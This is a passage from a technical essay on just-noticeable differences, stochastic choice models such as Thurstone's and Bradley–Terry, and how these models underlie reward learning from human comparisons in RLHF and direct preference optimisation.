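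Koida also uses the size of the threshold to separate two reasons for having no preference. The nurse may be indifferent between a 49% and a 51% chance of the hospital job, but choose it when she can have either job for certain. This is imperfect discrimination, which a finer sense of probability would improve, and her threshold in this direction is finite. Or she may be undecided even when she can have either job for certain, because she does not know which kind of life she would like better. A finer sense of probability would not resolve this uncertainty about tastes, which Koida represents by an infinite threshold and connects to models in which a person has several utility functions and prefers one option only when all of them agree.

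The same structure appears when two people have to agree. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) point out that Pareto dominance, which ranks one option above another only if somebody gains and nobody loses, violates both of Luce's main axioms for semiorders. Two options can differ greatly for each person and still be unranked because one person gains and the other loses. The lack of a ranking therefore doesn't show that the options are close in utility, whether the conflict is between two people or between two things that one person cares about.

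### What the rescaled utility measures

Even where rescaling works, the new numbers may not measure what the options are worth. With a threshold of 10%, there are 7.3 JNDs between €100 and €200 but only one between €1,000 and €1,100, so the first €100 difference is about seven times as large as the second on the new scale.

The linear and logarithmic scales represent the same preferences between sure sums, but they can rank a gamble and a sure sum differently. Suppose the person can have €400 for certain or an even chance of €100 or €1,000. On the linear scale, where utility is the amount of money, the gamble is worth 550 on average, more than the sure sum's 400. On the logarithmic scale, €400 is 14.5 JNDs above €100 and €1,000 is 24.2 JNDs above it, so the gamble is worth 12.1 JNDs on average, less than the sure sum's 14.5.

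Adding a wave to the logarithm would not change the recommendation. On any scale with a constant threshold, €400 is at least 14 thresholds above €100 and €1,000 is at most 25 above it, so the gamble is worth at most 12.5 thresholds more than €100. The recommendation therefore comes from requiring a constant threshold. If the person maximises her expected amount of money but discriminates less finely between large sums, following the constant-threshold scale will lead her to the wrong choice.

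Luce's theory already included a case in which utility cannot be rescaled freely. He examined what form the JND function takes when some options are risky and utility is linear in probability. A lottery's utility must then equal the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, which leaves only the zero and the unit of the scale to choose. If the threshold varies on that scale, changing the zero or the unit cannot make it constant.

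If every JND felt equally large, Weber's law would imply that the felt strength of a stimulus grows with the logarithm of its physical intensity, as Fechner held. But Argenziano and Gilboa note that researchers now regard a power law proposed by S. S. Stevens as the better approximation. So even where Weber's law holds, equal numbers of JNDs do not in general correspond to equal differences in sensation. There seems to be little reason to expect JNDs to match differences in value more closely.

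### Comparing people by their just-noticeable differences

The best case for treating JNDs as units of value comes from the need to compare utility between people. If utility is only ordinal, we cannot say whether a gain to one person outweighs a loss to another. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) illustrate the problem with two professors, Frank, who uses a wheelchair, and Ted, who can walk. Their department has one reserved parking space outside, and almost everybody would give it to Frank. Yet both men teach their students that comparisons of utility between people have no scientific basis.

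Counting JNDs gives us a way to compare how much two people want something. Suppose that losing the space would leave Frank ten JNDs worse off and Ted only two, because Frank notices every extra stretch of the way and Ted hardly notices any. Argenziano and Gilboa hold that we can then meaningfully say Frank wants the space more. This requires only that differences in utility be comparable, not that misery or bliss be the same for everyone. The comparison doesn't settle who should get the space, because someone could accept it and still give Ted's JNDs more weight.

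They add an axiom called Consistency to get from the comparison to a decision. A planner chooses between allocations, which specify what each person gets. The planner's preferences form a semiorder with threshold δ₀. Consistency requires that if two allocations differ only in what one person gets, the planner prefers one of them exactly when that person does.

From this axiom they derive a weighted sum of utilities, in which each person's weight is inversely proportional to his threshold. Suppose Frank's utility rises by slightly more than his threshold and nothing changes for Ted. Frank prefers the new allocation, so the planner does too, and social utility has risen by more than δ₀. If Frank's utility rises by exactly his threshold, neither he nor the planner has a preference, so social utility has risen by at most δ₀. Since utilities are continuous, one JND for Frank must add exactly δ₀.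 The same argument applies to Ted, whatever Frank has. Giving the space to Frank instead of Ted therefore changes social utility by 10δ₀ − 2δ₀, or 8δ₀. The formula holds for allocations that differ by whole numbers of JNDs. For other allocations, the theorem shows only that social utility is continuous and rises with each person's utility.

Surprisingly, this modest axiom implies both that utilities are added and how they are weighted. The result depends mostly on the requirement that the planner be no more sensitive than the person affected. If the planner had to follow people's strict preferences but could also act on differences they don't notice, many other weights would be possible, and so would rules that don't add utilities at all. Argenziano and Gilboa defend the requirement by saying that such differences are "too close to be worth worrying about". They also acknowledge that it implicitly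 equates one person's JND with another's. Someone who thinks that a JND matters more to Frank than to Ted would therefore reject the axiom, so the theorem clarifies Edgeworth's principle more than it supports it.

An earlier derivation by Yew-Kwang Ng, from 1975, instead assumes that society should prefer x to y if at least half of the people do and nobody prefers y to x. With two people, society should then prefer to take a cent from somebody who won't notice and give it to somebody who will. Argenziano and Gilboa object that such a transfer feels like deception, because a loss that nobody notices now may become noticeable later. Consistency avoids this problem because it applies only when everybody else's share stays exactly the same. But they can't simply extend Consistency to let society follow the only person who notices a change. Taking a cent from each of a million people could make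 one person rich, and moving the money from one recipient to the next in this way would produce cycles of strict preference.

If everybody has a threshold of 10%, somebody with €1,100 loses one JND when taxed €100, while somebody with €200 loses 7.3. Argenziano and Gilboa conclude that support for progressive taxation can follow from facts about perception, together with the rule of "one person, one jnd". But the rule may call for more progressive taxes than its supporters want. If the aim is to lose as few JNDs as possible and taxes do not affect what people earn, the richest person should pay the whole tax until she has no more than the next richest.

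A harder case is sharing two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary, between a connoisseur and a novice. The bottles are many JNDs apart for the connoisseur, but the novice can barely distinguish them. Counting JNDs therefore gives the better bottle to the connoisseur. The objection is that he may have acquired his taste by being rich enough to drink good wine. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that taste can be educated. In their two-period model, a person who drinks good wine in the first period discriminates more finely in the second, so it can be worth giving the novice some of it at the start. This answers the objection only for novices who can learn, because the model gives no such reason to share the good wine with someone whose palate never improves.

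A deeper problem arises from Argenziano and Gilboa's remark, in their 2016 paper, that a kitchen scale would bring out the true preferences of somebody who wants as little sugar as possible in her coffee. If the scale cuts her detection threshold to a tenth of what it was, her weight in the social sum becomes ten times as large, although sugar matters to her as much as before. A rule that measured importance would give her the same weight with or without the scale. Conversely, a person may be unable to detect a small amount of poison in her water, and so have no preference between two glasses, even though the difference matters a great deal to her health.

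The weights also depend on the success rate that defines a JND. Suppose Frank's threshold is a fifth of Ted's at the usual rate of 75%, but a third of Ted's at 90%. Frank's utility then gets five times the weight of Ted's if the rate is 75% and three times if it is 90%, and nothing about either man's welfare is a reason to choose one rate over the other. The choice makes no difference only if the ratio between people's thresholds is the same at every rate, which depends on how each person's chance of picking the better option grows with the gap between the options.

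## From thresholds to choice probabilities

A sharp threshold makes a person's answers change abruptly. In experiments, though, people's success rates rise gradually with the difference between the options.

*Double Threshold Digraphs* (Hamburger, McConnell and colleagues, 2017) softens the model by using two thresholds. A person never reports a preference when the utility gap is below the lower threshold, always reports it when the gap is above the upper one, and may or may not report it in between. This model fits any preferences without cycles, provided the upper threshold is large enough compared with the lower one. Suppose the nurse has a fourth hospital offer that she can rank with the other three, but still has no preference between any hospital and the clinic. Each hospital offer must be at least one lower threshold above the next in her ranking, so the best and worst are at least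 three lower thresholds apart. Both must also be within one upper threshold of the clinic, so they are at most two upper thresholds apart. The upper threshold must therefore be at least 1.5 times the lower.

Two thresholds don't specify how often she reports a preference when the value gap lies between them. For that we need a choice probability P(x, y), the probability that she picks x when she must choose between x and y. It is 50% when the two utilities are equal and rises with the value gap.

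### Thurstone's two noisy impressions

In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone derived such probabilities from the idea that an option does not make the same impression on a person every time. Suppose the impression of x follows a normal distribution with mean u(x) and standard deviation σx, and likewise for y. She picks whichever option makes the stronger impression at that moment. The difference between the two impressions is then also normal. Its mean is u(x) − u(y), and its standard deviation is

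s = √(σx² + σy² − 2rσxσy),

where r is the correlation between the impressions. She picks x when the difference is positive, so, as He and Natenzon restate the model in *Moderate Utility*,

P(x, y) = Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / s).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable falls below the point z standard deviations above its mean.

Thurstone's Case V assumes that every option has the same standard deviation σ and that impressions are uncorrelated. Then s is σ√2 for every pair, so each success rate has one fixed threshold. For a success rate of 75%, the threshold is a value gap of 0.67s, or about 0.95σ.

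In the general case, the same value gap can produce very different success rates. With a gap of 1 and standard deviations of 1, uncorrelated impressions give a success rate of 76%. If the correlation is 0.9, the rate rises to 99%. Impressions of two phones with the same camera might be correlated like this, because a person who overrates the camera overrates both phones, and the error cancels. If the impressions are uncorrelated but the standard deviation for y is 3, the rate falls to 62%.

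Just-noticeable differences therefore correspond to equal differences in utility only if s is the same for every pair. We cannot check this from the choice probabilities alone, because the general model has too many unknowns. Four options give six choice probabilities, but the model has four utilities, four standard deviations and six correlations.

### Luce's choice axiom and the Bradley–Terry model

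Luce reached a similar model in 1959 from an assumption about menus, his choice axiom. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues restate it in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2021). The probability of choosing an option from a large menu equals the probability that the choice from that menu falls within a smaller menu containing the option, times the probability of choosing the option when only the smaller menu is offered. If every option also has a positive chance of being chosen, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available.

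Suppose someone picks tea over coffee with odds of 3 to 1, and coffee over water with odds of 2 to 1. By the axiom, she chooses tea, coffee and water from the full menu in the proportions 6 : 2 : 1. The odds of tea over water are therefore 6 to 1, so she picks tea over water 86% of the time. Odds multiply along a chain of options, so their logarithms add. We can therefore give water a score of 0 and give every other drink its log-odds against water, which is 0.69 for coffee and 1.79 for tea. The difference between the tea and coffee scores is 1.10, which is the logarithm of 3, the odds of tea over coffee.

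The log-odds of any pair thus equal the difference between two scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If each score is the option's utility times a sensitivity β, then

P(x, y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

For a success rate of 75%, the odds are 3 to 1, so the value gap must be ln 3 / β, or about 1.1/β. For 90%, the odds are 9 to 1, so the gap must be ln 9 / β, which is twice as large. These thresholds are the same for all options. If we record a preference for x over y whenever the person picks x at least 75% of the time, the recorded preferences form a semiorder with threshold δ = ln 3 / β. Doubling β and halving all the utilities leaves every choice probability unchanged, so choices determine only the product of β and the utilities.

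The Bradley–Terry model can also be derived from noisy impressions if the noise is independent and equally spread, as in Case V, but follows an extreme-value distribution instead of a normal one. The two models are hard to distinguish in data. If both give 75% at some gap, then at twice that gap Bradley–Terry gives 90% and Case V gives 91%, and at three times the gap Bradley–Terry gives 96% and Case V gives 98%.

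One way to let sensitivity vary is to make it depend on the time available. In an example from Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, a person chooses between square codes made up of 441 black or white squares and earns a euro for each black square in the code she picks. With t seconds to decide, the log-odds of picking x over y are

(u(x) − u(y)) / λ(t) + α(x) − α(y).

The noise λ(t) shrinks as she gets more time, and α is a bias towards certain options, such as eye-catching ones. With no time, her choices depend only on the biases. With unlimited time, she always picks the best code, so her choices reveal the ranking but not the size of the gaps. With time between these extremes, her errors contain information about the gaps. This is the setting for what Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call psychometric utilities.

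Ignoring bias, if λ falls from 50 squares to 10, the gap she needs for 75% success falls from 55 squares to 11. The biases are the same at both deadlines, so they cancel when the two are compared, and the change in log-odds is proportional to the value gap. The model still assumes that, at any given deadline, sensitivity is the same for every pair.

### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

A model with fixed noise restricts how the choice probabilities of three options can fit together. Suppose a person picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time. There are three standard requirements for her choices between x and z:

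- Weak stochastic transitivity requires that she pick x over z at least half the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires that P(x, z) be greater than the smaller of P(x, y) and P(y, z), or that all three be equal.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires that P(x, z) be at least as large as the larger of the two.

If P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both 0.9 and P(x, z) is 0.6, only weak stochastic transitivity holds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two probabilities imply odds of 81 to 1 for x over z, so P(x, z) would have to be about 0.99.

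Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo proved in 1969 that strong transitivity is equivalent to simple scalability. Under simple scalability, each option has a position on a single scale, and the choice probability depends only on the positions of the two options being compared. The condition allows noise that grows along the scale, as Weber's law suggests, but not noise that depends on what kind of options a person is comparing.

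An example by the statistician L. J. Savage shows why strong transitivity is too demanding. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. A shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the first bicycle, but still can't decide between it and the pony. Strong transitivity would require the child to prefer the second bicycle to the pony just as clearly.

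Tversky and Russo found the same pattern in a task with right answers. They showed prison inmates pairs of rectangles and asked which was larger. The inmates picked a slightly larger rectangle over one of similar shape 85% of the time, but over one of a different shape only 67% of the time. The two smaller rectangles had the same area, and inmates who compared them with each other picked each half the time. The same difference in area therefore had almost two and a half times as much effect on the log-odds when the shapes were similar.

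He and Natenzon also give an example from biology, in which female túngara frogs chose mating call B over A in 63% of trials, A over C in 84%, and B over C in only 69%. The choices in both the rectangle and frog examples violate strong transitivity but satisfy moderate transitivity. A 1992 review that He and Natenzon cite reports that this pattern is common, with a few exceptions.

### Moderate utility

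If difficulty depends on the pair, a natural repair is to divide the utility difference by a measure of how unlike the options are:

P(x, y) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y)).

F is an increasing function, such as Thurstone's Φ. The measure d is a distance in the mathematical sense, so d(x, z) is at most d(x, y) + d(y, z). Henry Halff proposed this model, called moderate utility, in 1976. Thurstone's general case is an example of it, with s as the distance, as long as no two impressions are perfectly correlated. In Case V all distances are equal.

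He and Natenzon prove that, for finitely many options, choice probabilities fit a moderate utility model if and only if they are moderately transitive. One direction follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose the utility gap between x and y is at least k d(x, y), and the gap between y and z is at least k d(y, z). Then the gap between x and z is at least k[d(x, y) + d(y, z)], which is at least k d(x, z). The preference for x over z is therefore at least as strong as the weaker of the preferences for x over y and for y over z.

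The triple 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 fails this condition. If F is the Bradley–Terry curve and x and z are both at distance 1 from y, x and z would have to be 10.8 apart, but their distance can be at most 2, the sum of their distances from y. Without the condition on distances, the model can represent any probabilities that satisfy weak transitivity.

When difficulty can vary, choices reveal less about value. He and Natenzon's proof numbers the options by rank, uses those numbers as utilities, and constructs distances to match the probabilities. So the choices determine the order of the utilities but not the size of the gaps, and we need a theory of the distance to measure those. The choices do reveal something about the distances. In the rectangle experiment, the larger rectangle must be closer to the one of similar shape, because otherwise it would have been just as easy to compare with the other one.

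### Comparison complexity

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose such a theory for options with several attributes. They assume that comparisons are hard when a person has to weigh advantages against disadvantages. They multiply the difference between the options on each attribute by that attribute's importance. The value gap is the sum of these weighted differences, and the distance is the sum of their absolute values. Ease of comparison depends on the gap divided by the distance.

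Suppose someone uses 10 gigabytes of data a month, and her phone plan costs $10 a month plus $4 per gigabyte, or $50 in all. Two other plans would each cost her $41:

| Alternative plan | Change in monthly fee | Change in data cost | Saving | Distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11 a month, $3 per GB | $1 more | $10 less | $9 | $11 | 0.82 |
| $30 a month, $1.10 per GB | $20 more | $29 less | $9 | $49 | 0.18 |

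The saving is the same, but the second plan is harder to compare with her current one because a large disadvantage offsets most of a large advantage. If a plan were cheaper in both respects, the ratio would reach its maximum of 1.

The maximum does not depend on the size of the gap, so a plan that is a cent cheaper in both respects is as easy to recognise as one that is $10 cheaper. This is plausible for prices on a screen, but not for sugar in coffee. If the cups differ only in sugar and the drinker wants as little as possible, the ratio is 1 for every pair, yet she can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups. The theory accounts for the difficulty of making tradeoffs but not of perceiving small differences.

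Shubatt and Yang tested it with three kinds of choice. In the first, people chose between phone plans for a customer with known data use and earned more if they picked the cheaper plan, so each of the 662 problems had a right answer. In the second, people chose between payments at different dates, in 1,097 problems. For the third, Shubatt and Yang used existing data on nearly 10,000 choices between lotteries. For payments and lotteries, the distance measures how differently the two options spread their money over time or across probabilities.

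They measured how often people erred, how often people changed their answer when the same problem came up again, and how uncertain people said they were. All three fell as the ratio rose, even after controlling for the value gap. With phone plans, the error rate was about 5% when one plan was better in every respect, or nearly so, and about five times as high at the lowest ratios. With delayed payments, it rose from about 5% to 50% as the ratio fell. Their model captured 70% for phone plans, and over 90% for payments and lotteries, of the variation in choice rates that a flexible statistical model could predict.

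The phone plans provide the strongest evidence because they are the only case where errors have an objective definition. For payments and lotteries, an error is a choice that goes against preferences estimated from the choices themselves, so somebody with unusual tastes may seem to make mistakes. Estimating preferences separately for each person gave similar results, though this was possible for only part of the lottery data.

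Shubatt and Yang also found that difficulty can distort how people value a single option. Most people would rather have a 94% chance of $4.75 than a 19% chance of $23.50, but when asked how much money each lottery is worth to them, they tend to put a higher price on the risky one. Shubatt and Yang argue that a lottery with a small chance of winning is hard to compare with sure sums, so people's valuations of it move towards the middle of the list of prices on offer. To test this, they asked people what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each lottery. This measure resembles the risky lotteries more than the safe ones, and people now valued the safe lotteries more highly, in line with their direct choices.

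### Difficult comparisons or different people

Most data on choice probabilities pool the answers of many people. If 60% of answers favour x, everybody may pick x 60% of the time, or 60% of people may always pick x and the rest never. In *Is Complexity the Problem?*, Si (2026) asks whether such differences between people could explain the patterns that other researchers attribute to difficult comparisons.

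In an experiment with snacks, 84% of people chose KitKat over M&M's, 58% chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, and 61% chose KitKat over Fruit Snacks. This violates strong transitivity, and one could conclude that chocolate is hard to compare with fruit. But a population in which nobody finds any comparison difficult gives the same figures:

- 58% rank KitKat first, M&M's second and Fruit Snacks third.
- 23% rank Fruit Snacks first, KitKat second and M&M's third.
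- 16% rank Fruit Snacks first, M&M's second and KitKat third.
- 3% rank KitKat first, Fruit Snacks second and M&M's third.

For three options, Si shows that a mixed population whose members each satisfy strong transitivity can produce the pooled probabilities exactly when

1 ≤ P(x, y) + P(y, z) + P(z, x) ≤ 2.

The reason is easiest to see for people who never waver. Anyone with a ranking agrees with either one or two of the three preferences around the loop, so the average number across people, which equals the sum of the three choice probabilities, must also lie between 1 and 2. For the triple 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, so differences between people can't explain these probabilities unless the comparisons also differ in difficulty. The sum for Tversky and Russo's rectangles is 1.68, so their figures don't require any difference in difficulty if they pool inmates who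 overestimated one shape with inmates who overestimated the other.

Differences between people can also explain loops, which the difficulty of the comparisons cannot explain alone. In the snack data, 58% chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, 58% chose Fruit Snacks over Reese's, and 58% chose Reese's over M&M's. A single person with these probabilities would violate even weak transitivity, however hard she found each comparison. Three equal groups with different rankings can produce the loop if their members choose the better of two snacks adjacent in their own ranking 87% of the time and always choose their favourite over their least favourite.

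Si applied the test to two datasets. In the snack data, 31 people each compared all pairs of 17 snacks once. The other dataset comes from an experiment on which of two distorted images looks more like the original, with 40 answers per pair. The table shows how often the pooled choices violated each requirement.

| Requirement | Snacks, groups of three | Snacks, groups of five | Images, groups of three | Images, groups of five |
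|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong transitivity | 41.8% | 99.0% | 29.8% | 92.6% |
| Moderate transitivity | 10.7% | 57.7% | 3.4% | 24.6% |
| Weak transitivity | 4.0% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 7.3% |
| Mixture of people who each satisfy strong transitivity | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Some of the violations in the first three rows must be due to chance, since a percentage based on 31 answers can easily be off by nine points. Even so, mixtures of people fit far better than difficulty alone, and they can't fit just any data. Among randomly generated probabilities for five options, 4.8% fit a mixture, while 11.7% satisfy weak transitivity. Tastes also differed in a separate task, where the same people compared each snack with a 3 Musketeers bar ten times. For M&M's and Fruit Snacks, 26 of the 31 never changed their answer about either snack. Of these 26, nine ranked Fruit Snacks above the bar and M&M's below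 it, while six had the opposite order.

Si concludes that heterogeneity alone explains the violations well in both experiments. Pooled violations are therefore weaker evidence of difficulty, though the comparisons may still have differed in difficulty. Si also proves that, with up to five options, mixtures of people who satisfy moderate transitivity produce exactly the same pooled probabilities as mixtures of people who satisfy strong transitivity. The groups in the table therefore could not have revealed the kind of difficulty that moderate utility describes, even if everyone had experienced it.

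Shubatt and Yang's phone plans avoid part of this problem, because differences in taste cannot make the more expensive plan the right answer. People may still differ in how they misjudge fees and data charges. Fully separating the two explanations would require many repeated choices by the same person over every pair, and researchers can rarely collect that much data.

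## Learning a reward function from pairwise comparisons

Developers who train AI systems on human comparisons usually have even less data about each pair, because one annotator judges it once. They estimate one reward function from many such judgments by different people, then train a system to maximise it.

### The first large experiments

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train simulated robots and game-playing programs on tasks that people can recognise but can't easily specify or demonstrate, such as a backflip. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every moment of behaviour, and supplying these by hand would take a person hundreds or thousands of hours. So they asked people to compare pairs of short clips, and used the comparisons to train a neural network to predict the rewards. Earlier researchers had tried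 this on much simpler tasks.

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. A program selects pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. She picks the better clip, calls them equally good, or says that she can't compare them.
3. A second algorithm refits the reward network to all the answers so far. "Equally good" counts as half a vote for each clip, and pairs that she couldn't compare are left out.

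On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons the agents learned a lot in most of them, but the one playing Qbert never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, though the researchers made these comparisons themselves.

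The comparisons had to continue throughout training, because early clips did not include behaviour that the agent learned later. When the reward network was trained only on early clips, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

### Fitting the scores

With language models, the options are answers y to a prompt x, the text a user enters. Developers usually sample both answers in a pair from a language model already trained on examples of good answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues describe in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The reward model is often a copy of the same language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y).

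The Bradley–Terry model, with its sensitivity set to 1, gives the probability of the choice that the annotator made:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)))).

The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of these probabilities. Developers maximise it by minimising the sum of −log P over all comparisons, usually a small batch at a time.

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 0.2 and answer B at 1.0, and the annotator picks A. The probability P of that choice under the model was 31%. The gradient of log P is 1 − P with respect to the chosen answer's score and −(1 − P) with respect to the rejected one's, or 0.69 and −0.69 here. With a step size of 0.5, A rises by 0.345 to 0.545, B falls by the same amount to 0.655, and the probability of picking A becomes 47%. If the annotator had picked B, the more probable choice, each score would have moved by only 0.155.

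If annotators judge the same pair many times and pick A 75% of the time, the choices of A widen the reward gap and the choices of B narrow it. These effects balance when the model also predicts 75%, which requires a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. If annotators always pick A, no choice narrows the gap, so it grows until something else stops it, such as a penalty on large weights.

Christiano and colleagues modified the formula to assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because they expected people to make some errors however large the difference is. Under the plain formula, a mistaken click on a pair whose scores differ by 10 changes the scores almost as much as any single answer can, because the predicted probability of that answer was close to zero. Under the modified formula, the wrong answer always has a probability of at least 5%, so the click hardly changes the scores.

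A real reward model computes every score from the same network weights, so a gradient step on one comparison also changes the scores of other answers. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of features, such as length and number of factual errors. If answer A is shorter than answer B and the annotator picks A, the step lowers the weight on length, which reduces the score of every long answer.

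The likelihood depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it. If annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, adding a different number for each prompt doesn't change it either. A score of 5 for a poem and 2 for a piece of code therefore doesn't mean the poem is better. Because the comparisons don't determine the average reward, Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to an average of zero. They also scaled them to a constant standard deviation.

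The scale of the learned reward depends on how consistent the annotators are. Since the formula fixes the sensitivity at 1, the learned reward estimates β times the true utility, plus a constant for each prompt. This β can reflect disagreement between annotators instead of any one person's inconsistency. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the same formula for annotators who are each completely consistent but differ from one another, provided that their disagreements have the same spread for every pair.

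### How the scores shape behaviour

A language model's policy π gives each answer a probability π(y | x). If developers trained only for the highest average reward, the best policy would always give the top-scoring answer, even if its score was a mistake. They therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the language model as it was before this stage. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and answers should remain diverse. The policy then maximises the average of

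r(x, y) − λ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

The average of the logarithm is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and λ sets its price. (Many papers write β for λ.)

Suppose we move a little probability from one answer to another. The objective changes in proportion to the difference between the two answers' values of the expression above. At the optimum no such move can help, so the expression must have the same value for all answers to a prompt. Solving for π gives

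π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A constant added to all rewards for a prompt cancels out, so it does no harm that comparisons leave this constant open.

The sizes of the gaps do matter, however. Here are three answers to one prompt, with three sets of rewards and penalties that all rank them in the same order:

| | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer |
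|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Rewards 0, 1, 2 with λ = 1 | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| Rewards 0, 1.9, 2 with λ = 1 | 13% | 50% | 37% |
| Rewards 0, 1, 2 with λ = 0.5 | 4% | 16% | 80% |

When the middle answer is almost as good as the best one, the policy gives it most often, because the reference policy already favoured it. A policy is in effect a lottery over answers, and choosing between lotteries requires cardinal utilities.

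The formula also links annotators' choices directly to the system's behaviour. If the reward model fits their choices exactly, e raised to the reward gap between two answers equals the odds that they pick one over the other. The trained policy's odds between the two answers are then the reference policy's odds multiplied by the annotators' odds to the power 1/λ. When λ is below 1, this magnifies differences in how consistently annotators choose. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often and annotators pick A 75% of the time, at odds of 3 to 1. With λ = 1, the best policy gives A three times as often as B. With λ = 0.1, one of the values that Rafailov and colleagues tried, it gives A 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as often. If annotators had picked A only 60% of the time, the best policy with λ = 0.1 would give A about 58 times as often as B.

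If everybody's sensitivity doubled for every pair, all the rewards would double, and developers could restore the old policy by doubling λ. But no choice of λ can correct for sensitivity that differs from pair to pair.

### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning against a reward model is complicated and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving the policy formula for the reward:

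r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ log Z(x).

Z(x) would take a great deal of computation to calculate, since it sums over all possible answers. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward gap. One can then put the gap into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and adjust the language model itself until its probabilities fit the annotators' choices. This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

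The gradient of the DPO loss has the same form as before. Each comparison makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, and the update is weighted more heavily when the annotator's choice was less probable under the current policy. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

In the DPO paper's tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did about as well as reinforcement learning or better. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to a human-written summary 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning method. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons.

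*Direct Preference Optimization* also proves that the new form can represent every reward function that the Bradley–Terry model can, up to the constant for each prompt. So although DPO has no separate reward model, it still assumes that the log-odds of annotators' choices represent a reward gap, with one sensitivity for all pairs.

Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas reinforcement learning keeps generating new answers and scoring them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), reports that methods with a fixed dataset need comparisons that cover whatever any policy might produce, while reinforcement learning needs comparisons that cover only what the best policy produces. Some developers therefore alternate between generating new answers for comparison and running DPO. The survey also describes variants of DPO for cases where annotators all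 agree. One, identity preference optimisation, replaces the likelihood with a squared error that is smallest at a fixed gap, so unanimous choices no longer push the two answers' probabilities apart without limit.

### How many comparisons are needed

Estimating a separate score for each of N options from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Public rankings of chatbots easily meet this requirement. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites one with 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward learning, by contrast, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers give only N/2 comparisons. Reward learning can work with so few only because the network scores answers by their features, so a comparison of two answers also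 provides information about similar ones.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* identifies two quantities that govern how well a reward function can be learned from pairwise comparisons. The first is the margin, the gap between the true scores of two answers. An estimated gap can be quite wrong and still have the right sign if the true gap is large.

The second is connectivity. Suppose annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D. Adding 5 to the scores of both C and D doesn't change how well the scores fit the data, so we can't tell whether A is better than C. The same can happen with features. If the two answers in every pair have the same length, the comparisons don't show whether people prefer longer answers.

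Connectivity is based on a ratio defined for any two candidate reward functions. The numerator is the mean squared difference between their gaps on the pairs that annotators compared. The denominator is how much the difference between the two functions varies across the answers one wants to score. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio for any two candidates. If it is close to zero, some two candidates agree on nearly all the compared pairs but disagree about the answers one wants to score.

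For any margin k, the share of test pairs that the learned scores rank correctly is, with high probability, at least

(share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k) − D · C / (k² · connectivity),

where D is a constant and C depends on how flexible the network is and how much data there is. C typically shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. To get the same guarantee for gaps half as large, one would then need 16 times as many comparisons. This is a worst-case bound, so actual learning may need far fewer.

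Simulations with 16 items agreed with the theory. Spacing the true scores evenly, without changing their order, made the learned ranking more accurate when there were few comparisons, but the advantage shrank with more comparisons. Pairing winners mostly with very bad or mostly with very good alternatives lowered connectivity, and low connectivity was associated with poor accuracy. Raising connectivity helped only if the margins were already large enough.

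In a further test, the researchers trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets, then tested all four models on pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
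| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

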